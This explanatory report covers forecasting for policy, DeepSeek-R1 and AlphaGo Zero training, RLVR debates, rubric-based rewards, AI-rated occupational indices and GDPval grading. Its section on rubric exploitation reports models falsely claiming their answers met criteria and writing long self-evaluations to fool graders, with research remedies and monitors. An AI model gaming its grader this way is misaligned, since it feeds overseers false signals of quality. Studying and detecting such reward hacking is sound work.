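The programme reduces the risk by 10 percentage points in both good and bad years. But a perfect conditional forecaster would report a 50% risk with the programme and 30% without it, because governments adopt it mostly in bad years. A minister who treated these forecasts as advice would cancel a useful programme, and the forecaster would still get an excellent Brier score.

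Forecasters can reduce the error by asking about each kind of year separately, and an AI system could easily work through hundreds of such combinations. This helps only if the combinations include the factors that influenced the government's decision. Conditional questions also have a problem of selective labels, since nobody can score the forecast for the option that the government rejected. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts, because they can reload a saved game and change one decision. They can then compare the outcomes of both options, but skill at predicting a game may not carry over to real governments.

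Forecasts of randomised trials come closest to advice that researchers can check, because a trial directly measures the effect of a policy. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts to predict how 15 different incentives and messages would affect people's effort at a simple typing task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank and citations did not predict accuracy, and non-experts ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. A developer who wanted such forecasts would do better to average those of many people than to hire one famous professor.

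Experience with similar trials may matter more than rank. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos collected 126 trials by two US "nudge units", teams that test small changes such as clearer letters to citizens. The trials raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Most forecasters overestimated the nudge units' results, but forecasts by people who worked in such units were almost exactly right on average. These people had also seen the unsuccessful trials, which journals tend not to publish. Models trained on published studies may overestimate effects for the same reason.

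Even when a forecast of a trial's result is correct, someone still has to choose the goals and propose options worth testing. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company suggests that using forecasts may be harder than making them accurate. Policy experts can help by writing out how they would turn a set of forecasts into a recommendation. They can state their goals separately so that a model can apply the same reasoning for a client with different goals.

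### Ratings for forecasts and advice

| Work | Cost | Delay | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a defined event | Very low once the result is known | Days to months for most questions, seconds for past events | Low if the question is precise |
| Forecasting a policy trial | High, because somebody has to run the trial | Months to decades | Low to moderate |
| Advising which policy to adopt | Very high, because a fair test needs a comparison group and often many analysts | Years to decades | High, for both the effects and the goals |

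## Training experiments with and without expert data

A verifier can score a model's attempts but doesn't show the model how to improve, so human examples are unnecessary only if the model can produce some good attempts without them. Researchers have tested this by training similar systems with and without expert data.

### From human games to self-play

DeepMind trained the first versions of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, partly on games played by people. A neural network learned to predict the moves in about 160,000 games between strong players, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, a version later called AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

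Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only from playing itself. It beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 after three days of training. After 40 days, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), a 200-point gap gives the stronger player a 75% chance of winning.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the match doesn't prove that training without human games helped. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the same design on human games. That network played better at first and was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

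Go is unusually suited to this method because a program that knows the rules can generate any legal position, play both sides and determine the winner. It can therefore play millions of games without human attention. No program can do the same for a litigator's work, because the rules of procedure don't determine how a jury will react to a witness.

### What DeepSeek removed and put back

In the last stage of its training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning, without human examples of reasoning. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing, it began this stage from a base model that had already read a great many such examples in 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues explain that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning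 to select from. Some of the pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models.

People also supplied the questions used for reinforcement learning in the DeepSeek-R1 project. These included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. Although mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check, Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

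R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues report that its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read, so the team added some human work when training its successor, DeepSeek-R1. They kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions and had people rewrite some of them in a more natural style. A language model then used these as examples for rewriting many more, and people checked the results. This work was closer to editing than to demonstrating how to solve a math problem. Guo and colleagues write in their supplement that the main motive was a better product for users.

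The table follows the model from R1-Zero to R1. The second column of scores shows a new copy of the base model after it had learned from the rewritten examples, and the third shows the same copy after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The final model had further training on both reasoning and general requests. All the scores are percentages:

| Test | R1-Zero | After rewritten examples | After reasoning practice | Final R1 |
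|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 87.6 |

The rewritten examples greatly improved the model's ability to follow instructions, but it scored lower in mathematics than R1-Zero, which had learned by practising. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the small number of examples. Even the final model scored below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. This result is consistent with their view that human ways of reasoning can limit a model, but the two models differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

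Much of the later training data came from models too. The team collected about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 model-written reasoning solutions that had passed a check. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers to produce 66,000 preferences about helpfulness. The team used rewards based on such preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead the model to exploit them.

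DeepSeek had a model write some of the verifiers. According to the supplement by Guo and colleagues, the original tests for 7,655 contest problems were not public, so a model wrote programs to generate new ones. The team checked these tests against solutions that contestants had submitted years earlier, using correct solutions to remove faulty tests and incorrect ones to find tests that caught mistakes.

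### One update from eight attempts

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The model writes eight solutions. Two end with 47, and most of the others end with 53 because they count those 6 numbers twice.

A program compares each final answer with 47 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The training rule that DeepSeek used, called GRPO, then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

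advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

With two correct solutions out of eight, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58. If only one solution had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect.

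Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lower it for every token in the wrong ones. To keep the change small, the rule stops giving credit once a token's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, often 20%, so a token that starts at 10% earns no more credit in that update after it reaches 12%. The rule can also limit the change by penalising the model for moving far from an earlier copy of itself.

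The model becomes more likely to subtract the numbers it counted twice, even though nobody has told it to, because solutions that do so tend to earn a reward. But a solution that reached 47 through two mistakes that cancelled out would earn the same reward.

The model learns nothing when all eight solutions are wrong, so this training can help only if the model already succeeds occasionally. This is why the base model matters so much, and why researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach a model anything it couldn't already do.

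### Tasks that a model sets itself

A model can also write its own questions if a computer can work out the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model proposes small programming tasks and then tries to solve them. For example, it might write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, together with the input 3, 1, 3, 2. Python runs the program and returns 1, 2, 3. The model can then practise three kinds of task:

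- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
- Given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

Before accepting a task, the system runs the code to check that it works, is safe and gives the same result every time. The model gets a higher reward for proposing tasks that it solves only sometimes. If it succeeds in two attempts out of eight, the reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, while a task that it always solves gets no reward. The trained model outperformed comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected questions.

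People still supplied the pretrained model, the three kinds of task and the programming language that served as the verifier. The method also works only for questions that a computer can settle by running code. A model could invent questions about housing policy, for example, but it could not test the answers in a real city.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

Researchers who study what a model could do before training often use pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

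1 − (1 − p)^k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

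A made-up test with two problems shows how a model can improve on one measure and get worse on the other:

| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model has become much more reliable on problem A but has almost stopped finding the solution to problem B.

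To check whether the base model was only guessing, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems that models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. The base model was also already likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model produce its existing good solutions more often but does not add new ones, which other researchers call sharpening. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed.

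Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that training adds abilities that the average doesn't show. They tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. The model lost the ability to solve even more problems, so the total number it could solve fell. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

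Chen and colleagues blame the losses on practising too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem can hardly raise the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. In their main experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised one-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts from 75.2% to 70.6%.

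They then trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Their version of the training rule scores each failure as −1 regardless of how the other attempts in the group scored, so it can make failed solutions less likely and other solutions more likely. On difficult benchmarks, the resulting model solved more problems than its base model when each had 256 attempts per problem.

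A refined version of this method raised the share of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks, the gains were 0.4 percentage points or less. The experiments used only one training set and one fairly small model size. They are better evidence that RLVR need not narrow a model's abilities than that it can greatly extend them.

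Whether training adds abilities may depend on how familiar the task is. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They first trained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then used reinforcement learning. When this second stage concentrated on the rare digits, the network at first solved more cases but later forgot the common ones. A network without the earlier training did not show the same forgetting.

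Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models behave similarly. In an unfamiliar field, a model has little to forget, so learning from hard problems improves its overall performance. In mathematics and programming, where it already knows a lot, forgetting can cancel the gain. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes a consensus that RLVR sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

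The dispute continues, partly because the same result can support either side. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a small model through 13 stages of training. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 attempts. They interpret this as sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems and its internal signals of reasoning mistakes hardly changed. But the number of solvable problems rose, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that it fell.

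*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain a new ability by getting better at simpler ones. Suppose a task has five steps and a model gets each right 40% of the time. It will complete the task in about 1% of attempts (0.4⁵). If practice raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete the task 59% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but a client would reasonably say it had learned to do something new.

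Sharpening is valuable for professional work even if training does nothing else. A programmer can run 256 programs through tests and keep one that passes, but a client with 256 legal briefs would have to pay a lawyer to find a good one. A model that writes a good brief on the first attempt is therefore far more useful.

The dispute also helps to predict when a model will still need demonstrations. Training with a verifier can make occasional successes common, but a model that never succeeds may need to be shown how. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond a model's limit, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This improved results both when the model had one attempt at each problem and when it had 256. The teacher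 may be a stronger model, as it was in the comparison by Yue and colleagues, but for the strongest models the only better teachers are human experts.

### Reference answers and physicians' criteria

Many professional questions have an agreed answer that a simple program can't recognise. The reference answer to an economics question about a shortage might be "demand exceeds supply", while a model writes that buyers want more than sellers will provide. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), Su, Yu and colleagues used a language model to decide whether answers to college-level questions matched an expert's reference answers, in subjects including medicine, economics and education. Different grading models agreed closely when they had a reference answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a general-purpose model about ten times its size.

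Reference answers replace repeated grading by experts, but an expert still has to write or approve each one. They are also less suitable for advice to a patient, because two good replies may have little in common. Rubrics allow for this by awarding credit for separate qualities. A common formula, which appears in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights).

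Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. A rubric gives 5 points for recommending emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 for using plain language. A reply that recommends emergency care in plain language but doesn't ask about duration scores 7/10. *Rubrics as Rewards* points out that RLVR is a special case of this formula in which the only criterion is whether the answer is correct.

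OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) contains 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 such criteria, written by 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI built it as a test, but developers can use criteria of this kind for training.

OpenAI also compared the verdicts of its model grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians' judgements of whether answers met the criteria. The grader's macro F1 score was 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and random verdicts score about 0.5. It agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did in five of the seven themes. A model can therefore do much of the routine grading once physicians have set the criteria, though its agreement with them is far from perfect.

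Physicians' demonstrations were less useful. When OpenAI asked physicians to improve on its models' answers, they raised the scores of answers from its September 2024 models but not those from its April 2025 models. This suggests that experts can still define a good answer when they can no longer write a better one. It doesn't mean that the models were better doctors, because physicians don't normally write long replies to chat messages.

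Models can both write and apply rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* used models to write criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Training a small model on these rubrics raised its HealthBench score by up to about 30% compared with training on a grader's overall mark for each answer. The rubrics worked better when the model that wrote them could see a reference answer, so expert knowledge still helped even though no expert wrote the criteria.

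Rubrics can also improve training where an automatic verifier exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that trained on both checkable problems and open-ended questions graded by rubrics, and got better results than with either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that happened to reach the right answer, such as the two mistakes that cancel out in the counting example.

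### When a model exploits its rubric

A model may learn to persuade the grader instead of doing the work. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation or derivation the rubric required. After 600 training steps, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The training rule compares the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the rubric gives the model no further guidance when those scores are equal. The researchers regraded suspicious answers by requiring the grader to quote the text that supported each mark.

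*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites an earlier case in which a team's models produced long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader. The team then added criteria that penalised such tricks.

Researchers have proposed several other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each step so the model can't keep working towards the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in model-written rubrics and repairs them before training starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) build known biases into a grader so they can see when a model begins to exploit one and test whether an automatic monitor detects it.

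Without experts, it is hard to tell how well such remedies work. *Rubric Dropout* measures exploitation by grading answers with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. If the training grader accepts many criteria that the stronger one rejects, the model has probably learned to exploit the training grader. But the paper acknowledges that the stronger grader is not ground truth, and the comparison would miss any mistake that both graders make. Physicians could check a sample of high-scoring medical answers for such mistakes.

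### Whether skills transfer to other work

DeepSeek's results suggest that training on checkable tasks improves some abilities much more than others. After reinforcement learning on reasoning, an intermediate version of R1 gained 15 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 5 on SWE-bench Verified. It gained only 0.3 on following instructions and lost 3.8 on Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to user requests. If the training had improved all abilities, developers would need far less expert data for professions without verifiers.

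In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other fields. The researchers then trained versions of the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning often improved in other fields, while those trained to imitate written solutions tended to lose general abilities. The training method may therefore matter as much as the subject, and training on a large set of demonstrations from one profession could make a model worse at another.

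Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between more fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their dataset, Guru, contains 92,000 questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and the use of tables. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, when trained on other fields. They improved much less at logic, simulation and the use of tables unless the training included questions of the same kind.

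By analogy, general training may help a model more in professions that publish their reasoning than in those that keep it private. Judges publish long opinions, while lawyers rarely publish the advice that led a client to settle. But Guru contains only questions that can be checked automatically, so it can't show how much training in mathematics would improve a model's advice on whether to settle. To measure that, researchers would need lawyers to grade the advice.

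### Expert input removed and retained

| Experiment | Expert input removed | Expert input that remained |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Demonstrations | The rules of Go, which also provided the verifier |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Demonstrations of reasoning after pretraining | Human text in pretraining, questions, answer keys and tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Most human-written solutions | The same, plus people to edit and check examples |
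| *Absolute Zero* | Questions and answer keys | Human text in pretraining, the design of the tasks and the verifier |
| Su and colleagues | Labels for each new answer | A reference answer to each question |
| HealthBench | Most labels, once the model grader is good enough | Criteria, and audits of the grader |
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Hand-written rubrics and labels for each new answer | Reference answers, and audits of what the rubrics omit |
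| Huan and colleagues, and Guru | Some training data for related fields | Data for unfamiliar fields, and labels where no automatic check exists |

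## Ratings and blind grading across many occupations

Training experiments cover only a few subjects, mostly mathematics and programming. To compare occupations across the whole economy, researchers have used language models to rate thousands of job tasks. OpenAI has also asked professionals from 44 occupations to grade finished work.

### An index of what models could learn by practice

Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated 17,951 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of 894 occupations. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decided whether each task needs a human body. Tasks that do, 43.9% of the total, scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, where a higher score means that reinforcement learning would be easier:

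- Verification: whether a program could check the work, or only experts who disagree.
- Simulability: how cheaply a computer could imitate the setting.
- Observability: how much of the relevant information exists in digital form.
- Variability: how similar the cases are.
- Decision depth: how few decisions depend on earlier ones.
- Feedback: how soon and how specifically the model would learn what it did wrong.
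- Tool access: whether a program could operate the necessary software.
- Output: whether the work leaves something to grade.

The RL Feasibility Index gives all eight equal weight:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, weighted by their importance.

| Occupation | Index |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Proofreaders | 75.5 |
| Payroll clerks | 75.2 |
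| Tax preparers | 70.9 |
| Credit authorisers and clerks | 70.5 |
| Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations | 0 |

A high score doesn't necessarily mean anyone can check the outcome that matters. A program can check whether a credit clerk applied the lender's rules, but not whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared their index with the best-known earlier one, *GPTs are GPTs*. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), that index measures whether an early-2023 language model could at least halve the time a task takes without reducing quality. The two indices have a correlation of 0.912 across all occupations. It falls to 0.379 when both cover only tasks that don't need a body, and to −0.10 when the earlier ratings come from people rather than a model. The indices therefore agree mainly about which jobs are physical. They differ most about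 research, engineering and writing, where a model can save time but the work is hard to verify or simulate.

### Averages and weak links

An average can hide a fatal weakness. The table compares it with a weakest-link rule, which uses only the lowest of the eight scores:

| Scores | Average rule | Weakest-link rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on seven dimensions, 1 on verification | 87.5 | 0 |
| 8 on seven dimensions, 3 on verification | 70.8 | 22.2 |
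| 7 on all eight | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 10 on seven dimensions, 1 on tool access | 87.5 | 0 |

The first row is an extreme case. Under the scoring instructions, a task gets a 1 on verification only if it leaves nothing to inspect, so it should also score badly on output. The second row is more realistic, and its score of 70.8 would match the average for a tax preparer.

Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task nobody can verify is no easier to learn than one nobody can simulate. That is a reason to treat verifiability and simulability alike, but a weakest-link rule, which scores a task by its lowest rating, would also do so. They also say that training is impractical without simulability, yet the lowest possible simulability rating lowers a task's score by only 12.5 points.

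A weakest-link rule for all eight dimensions would be too strict, because a developer can often build a better interface to awkward software. A more sensible rule would let a low score on verification or simulability cap the total, and would average the other six scores.

Another problem is that mental health counsellors score 5 to 7 points above the median occupation, even though the scoring instructions give psychotherapy as an example of work whose success is contested. The median is only 28.9 because so many physical tasks score zero. The median rises to 56.4 when the index covers only digital tasks.

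### One factor behind eight scores

The eight scores largely rise and fall together. A single statistical factor explains 69.0% of their variation, and a second, almost entirely tool access, explains another 13.2%.

The criteria may really go together, since work that a program can check is often easy to simulate and gives quick feedback. But the model rated all eight dimensions in one response, so a single overall judgment of a task could have influenced every score. It did distinguish tool access from the rest. Researchers could test the other seven by requesting each score separately or by having people rate a sample. Until someone does, the index is weak evidence about whether cost, delay and contestability usually coincide.

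Nobody has yet validated the index against training results. Tomei and Klein Teeselink propose comparing it with AI adoption, but adoption also depends on wages and laws. A more direct test would be to build training environments for a random sample of tasks and measure how much a model improves on each with the same budget. The scoring instructions rely on the same assumption as Wei and Karpathy, that checkable work is easier to learn, so the index can't be evidence for it.

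### Disagreement between model raters

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, ranked the occupations almost identically to Gemini, with correlations of at least 0.965. GLM-5.3 gave tasks that passed the physical test a higher average score than Gemini did, 59.6 compared with 52.0.

Other studies found more disagreement. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite work by Yin and colleagues in which three models applied the instructions from *GPTs are GPTs* and agreed on only 57% to 73% of task labels. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how much generative AI could help with 1,100 combinations of task and occupation. The models ranked British jobs fairly similarly, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged across models from less than 0.1% to 38%. A government that offered retraining to everyone above that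 cut-off could reach almost nobody or more than a third of the workforce, depending on which model it used.

Running the same model again hardly changed the ranking, while switching to another version from the same company changed it as much as switching companies. Averaging all nine models raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but averaging can't remove a mistake the models share.

Agreement also depends on what is being rated. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) used fourteen models to rate the work described in Chinese job advertisements. The reliability of a single model was 0.92 for manual skill, 0.81 for exposure to language models and 0.57 for human complementarity, which is roughly how much a person still adds alongside AI. Model ratings are therefore less dependable for deciding where professionals are still needed than for identifying physical work.

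### Producing work and judging it

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates tasks in which a person produces something from tasks in which a person judges it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 19,265 task descriptions from 0 (pure evaluation) to 100 (pure execution). The scoring instructions give complex heart surgery as an example of a 90 and weld inspection as an example of a 12, so a higher score does not necessarily mean less skilled work. The average task score is 30 for insurance underwriters, 43 for accountants and 73 for mathematicians.

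Gan checked the model's scores against those of four people, who rated 200 randomly chosen descriptions without seeing the occupation or the model's answers. Two people's scores for the same description differed by 23.8 points on average. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of all four people's. For every group of three people, the model's scores predicted the group's average better than the fourth person's scores did. The model's scores are therefore close to the centre of human opinion, but people disagree too much for any single score to be treated as the correct one.

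Gan's formula for the share of work that an organisation can check is

share checked = min{1, m + (1 − m) · V / (κG)}

where m is the share of the checking that a machine can do, V is the reviewers' available time, κ is the human time needed per item and G is the number of items.

Suppose a law firm produces 100 briefs a week. Software can do 20% of the checking, and reviewers need two hours per brief to do the rest. The reviewers have 100 hours a week, enough for half of their part, so the firm checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the work. If AI doubles the number of briefs, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. If software could do all the checking, the share would be 100% in both cases.

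The formula assumes that reviewers' time is fixed in the short run. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output per developer more than doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell to 68%. If people had reviewed no more pull requests than before, the share would have fallen to about 43%, so they did review more. But the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only from about 8 to 9 per developer, which suggests that detailed reviewing hardly grew.

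### More papers and more reviewers

Gan also examined the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Submissions rose from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026, yet the number of reviews per paper has stayed at about four since 2021. From 2025, the conference required each submission to have an author registered as a reviewer. The average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, though it was still longer than in 2019. Reviewers' confidence in their own judgement fell slightly, from 3.77 to 3.62 out of 5, mostly before 2024.

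The correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations also fell, from 0.55 for 2019–2023 to 0.38 for 2024–2025 among papers based on proofs, and from 0.56 to 0.37 among papers based on benchmark results. The recent papers have had little time to collect citations, so the drop isn't good evidence that reviewing became worse.

The similarity between the two groups is more informative, because it illustrates that an automatic check saves reviewers' time only if the organisation uses it. A computer could in principle rerun many benchmark experiments, whereas someone has to read a proof. But ICLR's reviewers read both kinds of paper and don't rerun the code, so m is close to zero for both.

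### A shortage that would arrive late

Gan shares the concern of Catalini and colleagues that automating junior work could cause a later shortage of evaluators, and models when it would arrive. The number of senior evaluators, S, changes according to

S(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · S(t) + μ · N(t − L)

where N is the number of new juniors, L is the number of years they take to become senior, μ is the share who do so, and δ is the share of seniors who leave each year.

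In the long run S settles at μN/δ, so 20% fewer juniors eventually means 20% fewer seniors. If L is ten years, a fall in hiring in 2022 would not affect the number of seniors until about 2032. With δ at 3.3%, half of the eventual decline would have happened by about 2053.

Gan's employment data don't yet support this chain of events. White-collar occupations with more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, and Gan found no change in this pattern after 2022. Most of the pattern comes from differences between broad occupational groups, such as office support and healthcare. Within these groups, the estimated effect is about 80% smaller and not statistically significant.

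Gan also tested whether workers aged 22 to 30 in execution-heavy occupations had become less likely to have a job than older workers. The test found no effect, and it could have detected a change of about 0.8 percentage points. It doesn't measure hiring or include people who never entered the occupation, so it could miss the first sign of a broken career ladder.

A future fall in the number of seniors would not confirm the theory, because any lasting cut in junior hiring would cause one. Gan's more distinctive prediction is that each senior would also judge work less well. Testing this would require data linking people's early practice to the quality of their later judgements.

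### Professionals grading unlabelled work

OpenAI's GDPval graded work that models had produced. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to create 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each reviewed by people at least three times. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a person's without being told which was which. The blinding was imperfect because xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

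In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, and telling it to check its files carefully raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. A model trained on such verdicts would learn to improve its layouts as well as its reasoning.

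Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 if the grader preferred the person and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

A tie counts as half an agreement with either side. The automatic grader's agreement with professionals was 66%, compared with 71% among the professionals themselves. Graders choosing among the three verdicts at random, with equal probability, would reach 56%, so the automatic grader's margin over chance was about two-thirds of the professionals'. It was also less reliable on strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it was based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own answers.

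These figures are averages across occupations, so they can't show whether lawyers disagree more than software developers. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. As models improve, AI developers may need more graders per task to get equally reliable labels. When new experts examined work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison, they considered the model's version better in about 23% of ratings, bad or catastrophic in about 29%, and acceptable but weaker than the human version in most of the rest.

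Checking also takes away most of the time that a model saves. If a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the chance that the work is good enough and H the time a person needs to do the task. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster than a professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. The professional would finish only 1.12 times faster than without AI.

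If M is negligible, using the model saves time only when w is greater than R/H, the ratio of checking time to working time. In GDPval that ratio was 27%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, so trying the model first would have slowed professionals down. The calculation probably understates the benefit of the better models, because a professional could use or repair some of the work that lost. But it leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

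GDPval's graders had to judge the work before anyone could know its consequences. They could assess whether a sales forecast was clear and well reasoned, but not whether sales would match it. The tasks also came with unusually complete instructions. When GDPval shortened these to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. A developer who wants to train a model to do this would need professionals to show what they ask a client before they start work.

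## What AI developers buy from professionals

AI developers now spend several billion dollars a year on expert work, mostly through firms that recruit lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals as contractors. This spending is indirect evidence of which expertise still helps. Developers have little reason to pay for work a program can do for less, but they may also buy in haste, to keep up with rivals, or to test models rather than train them.

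### The firms and their contractors

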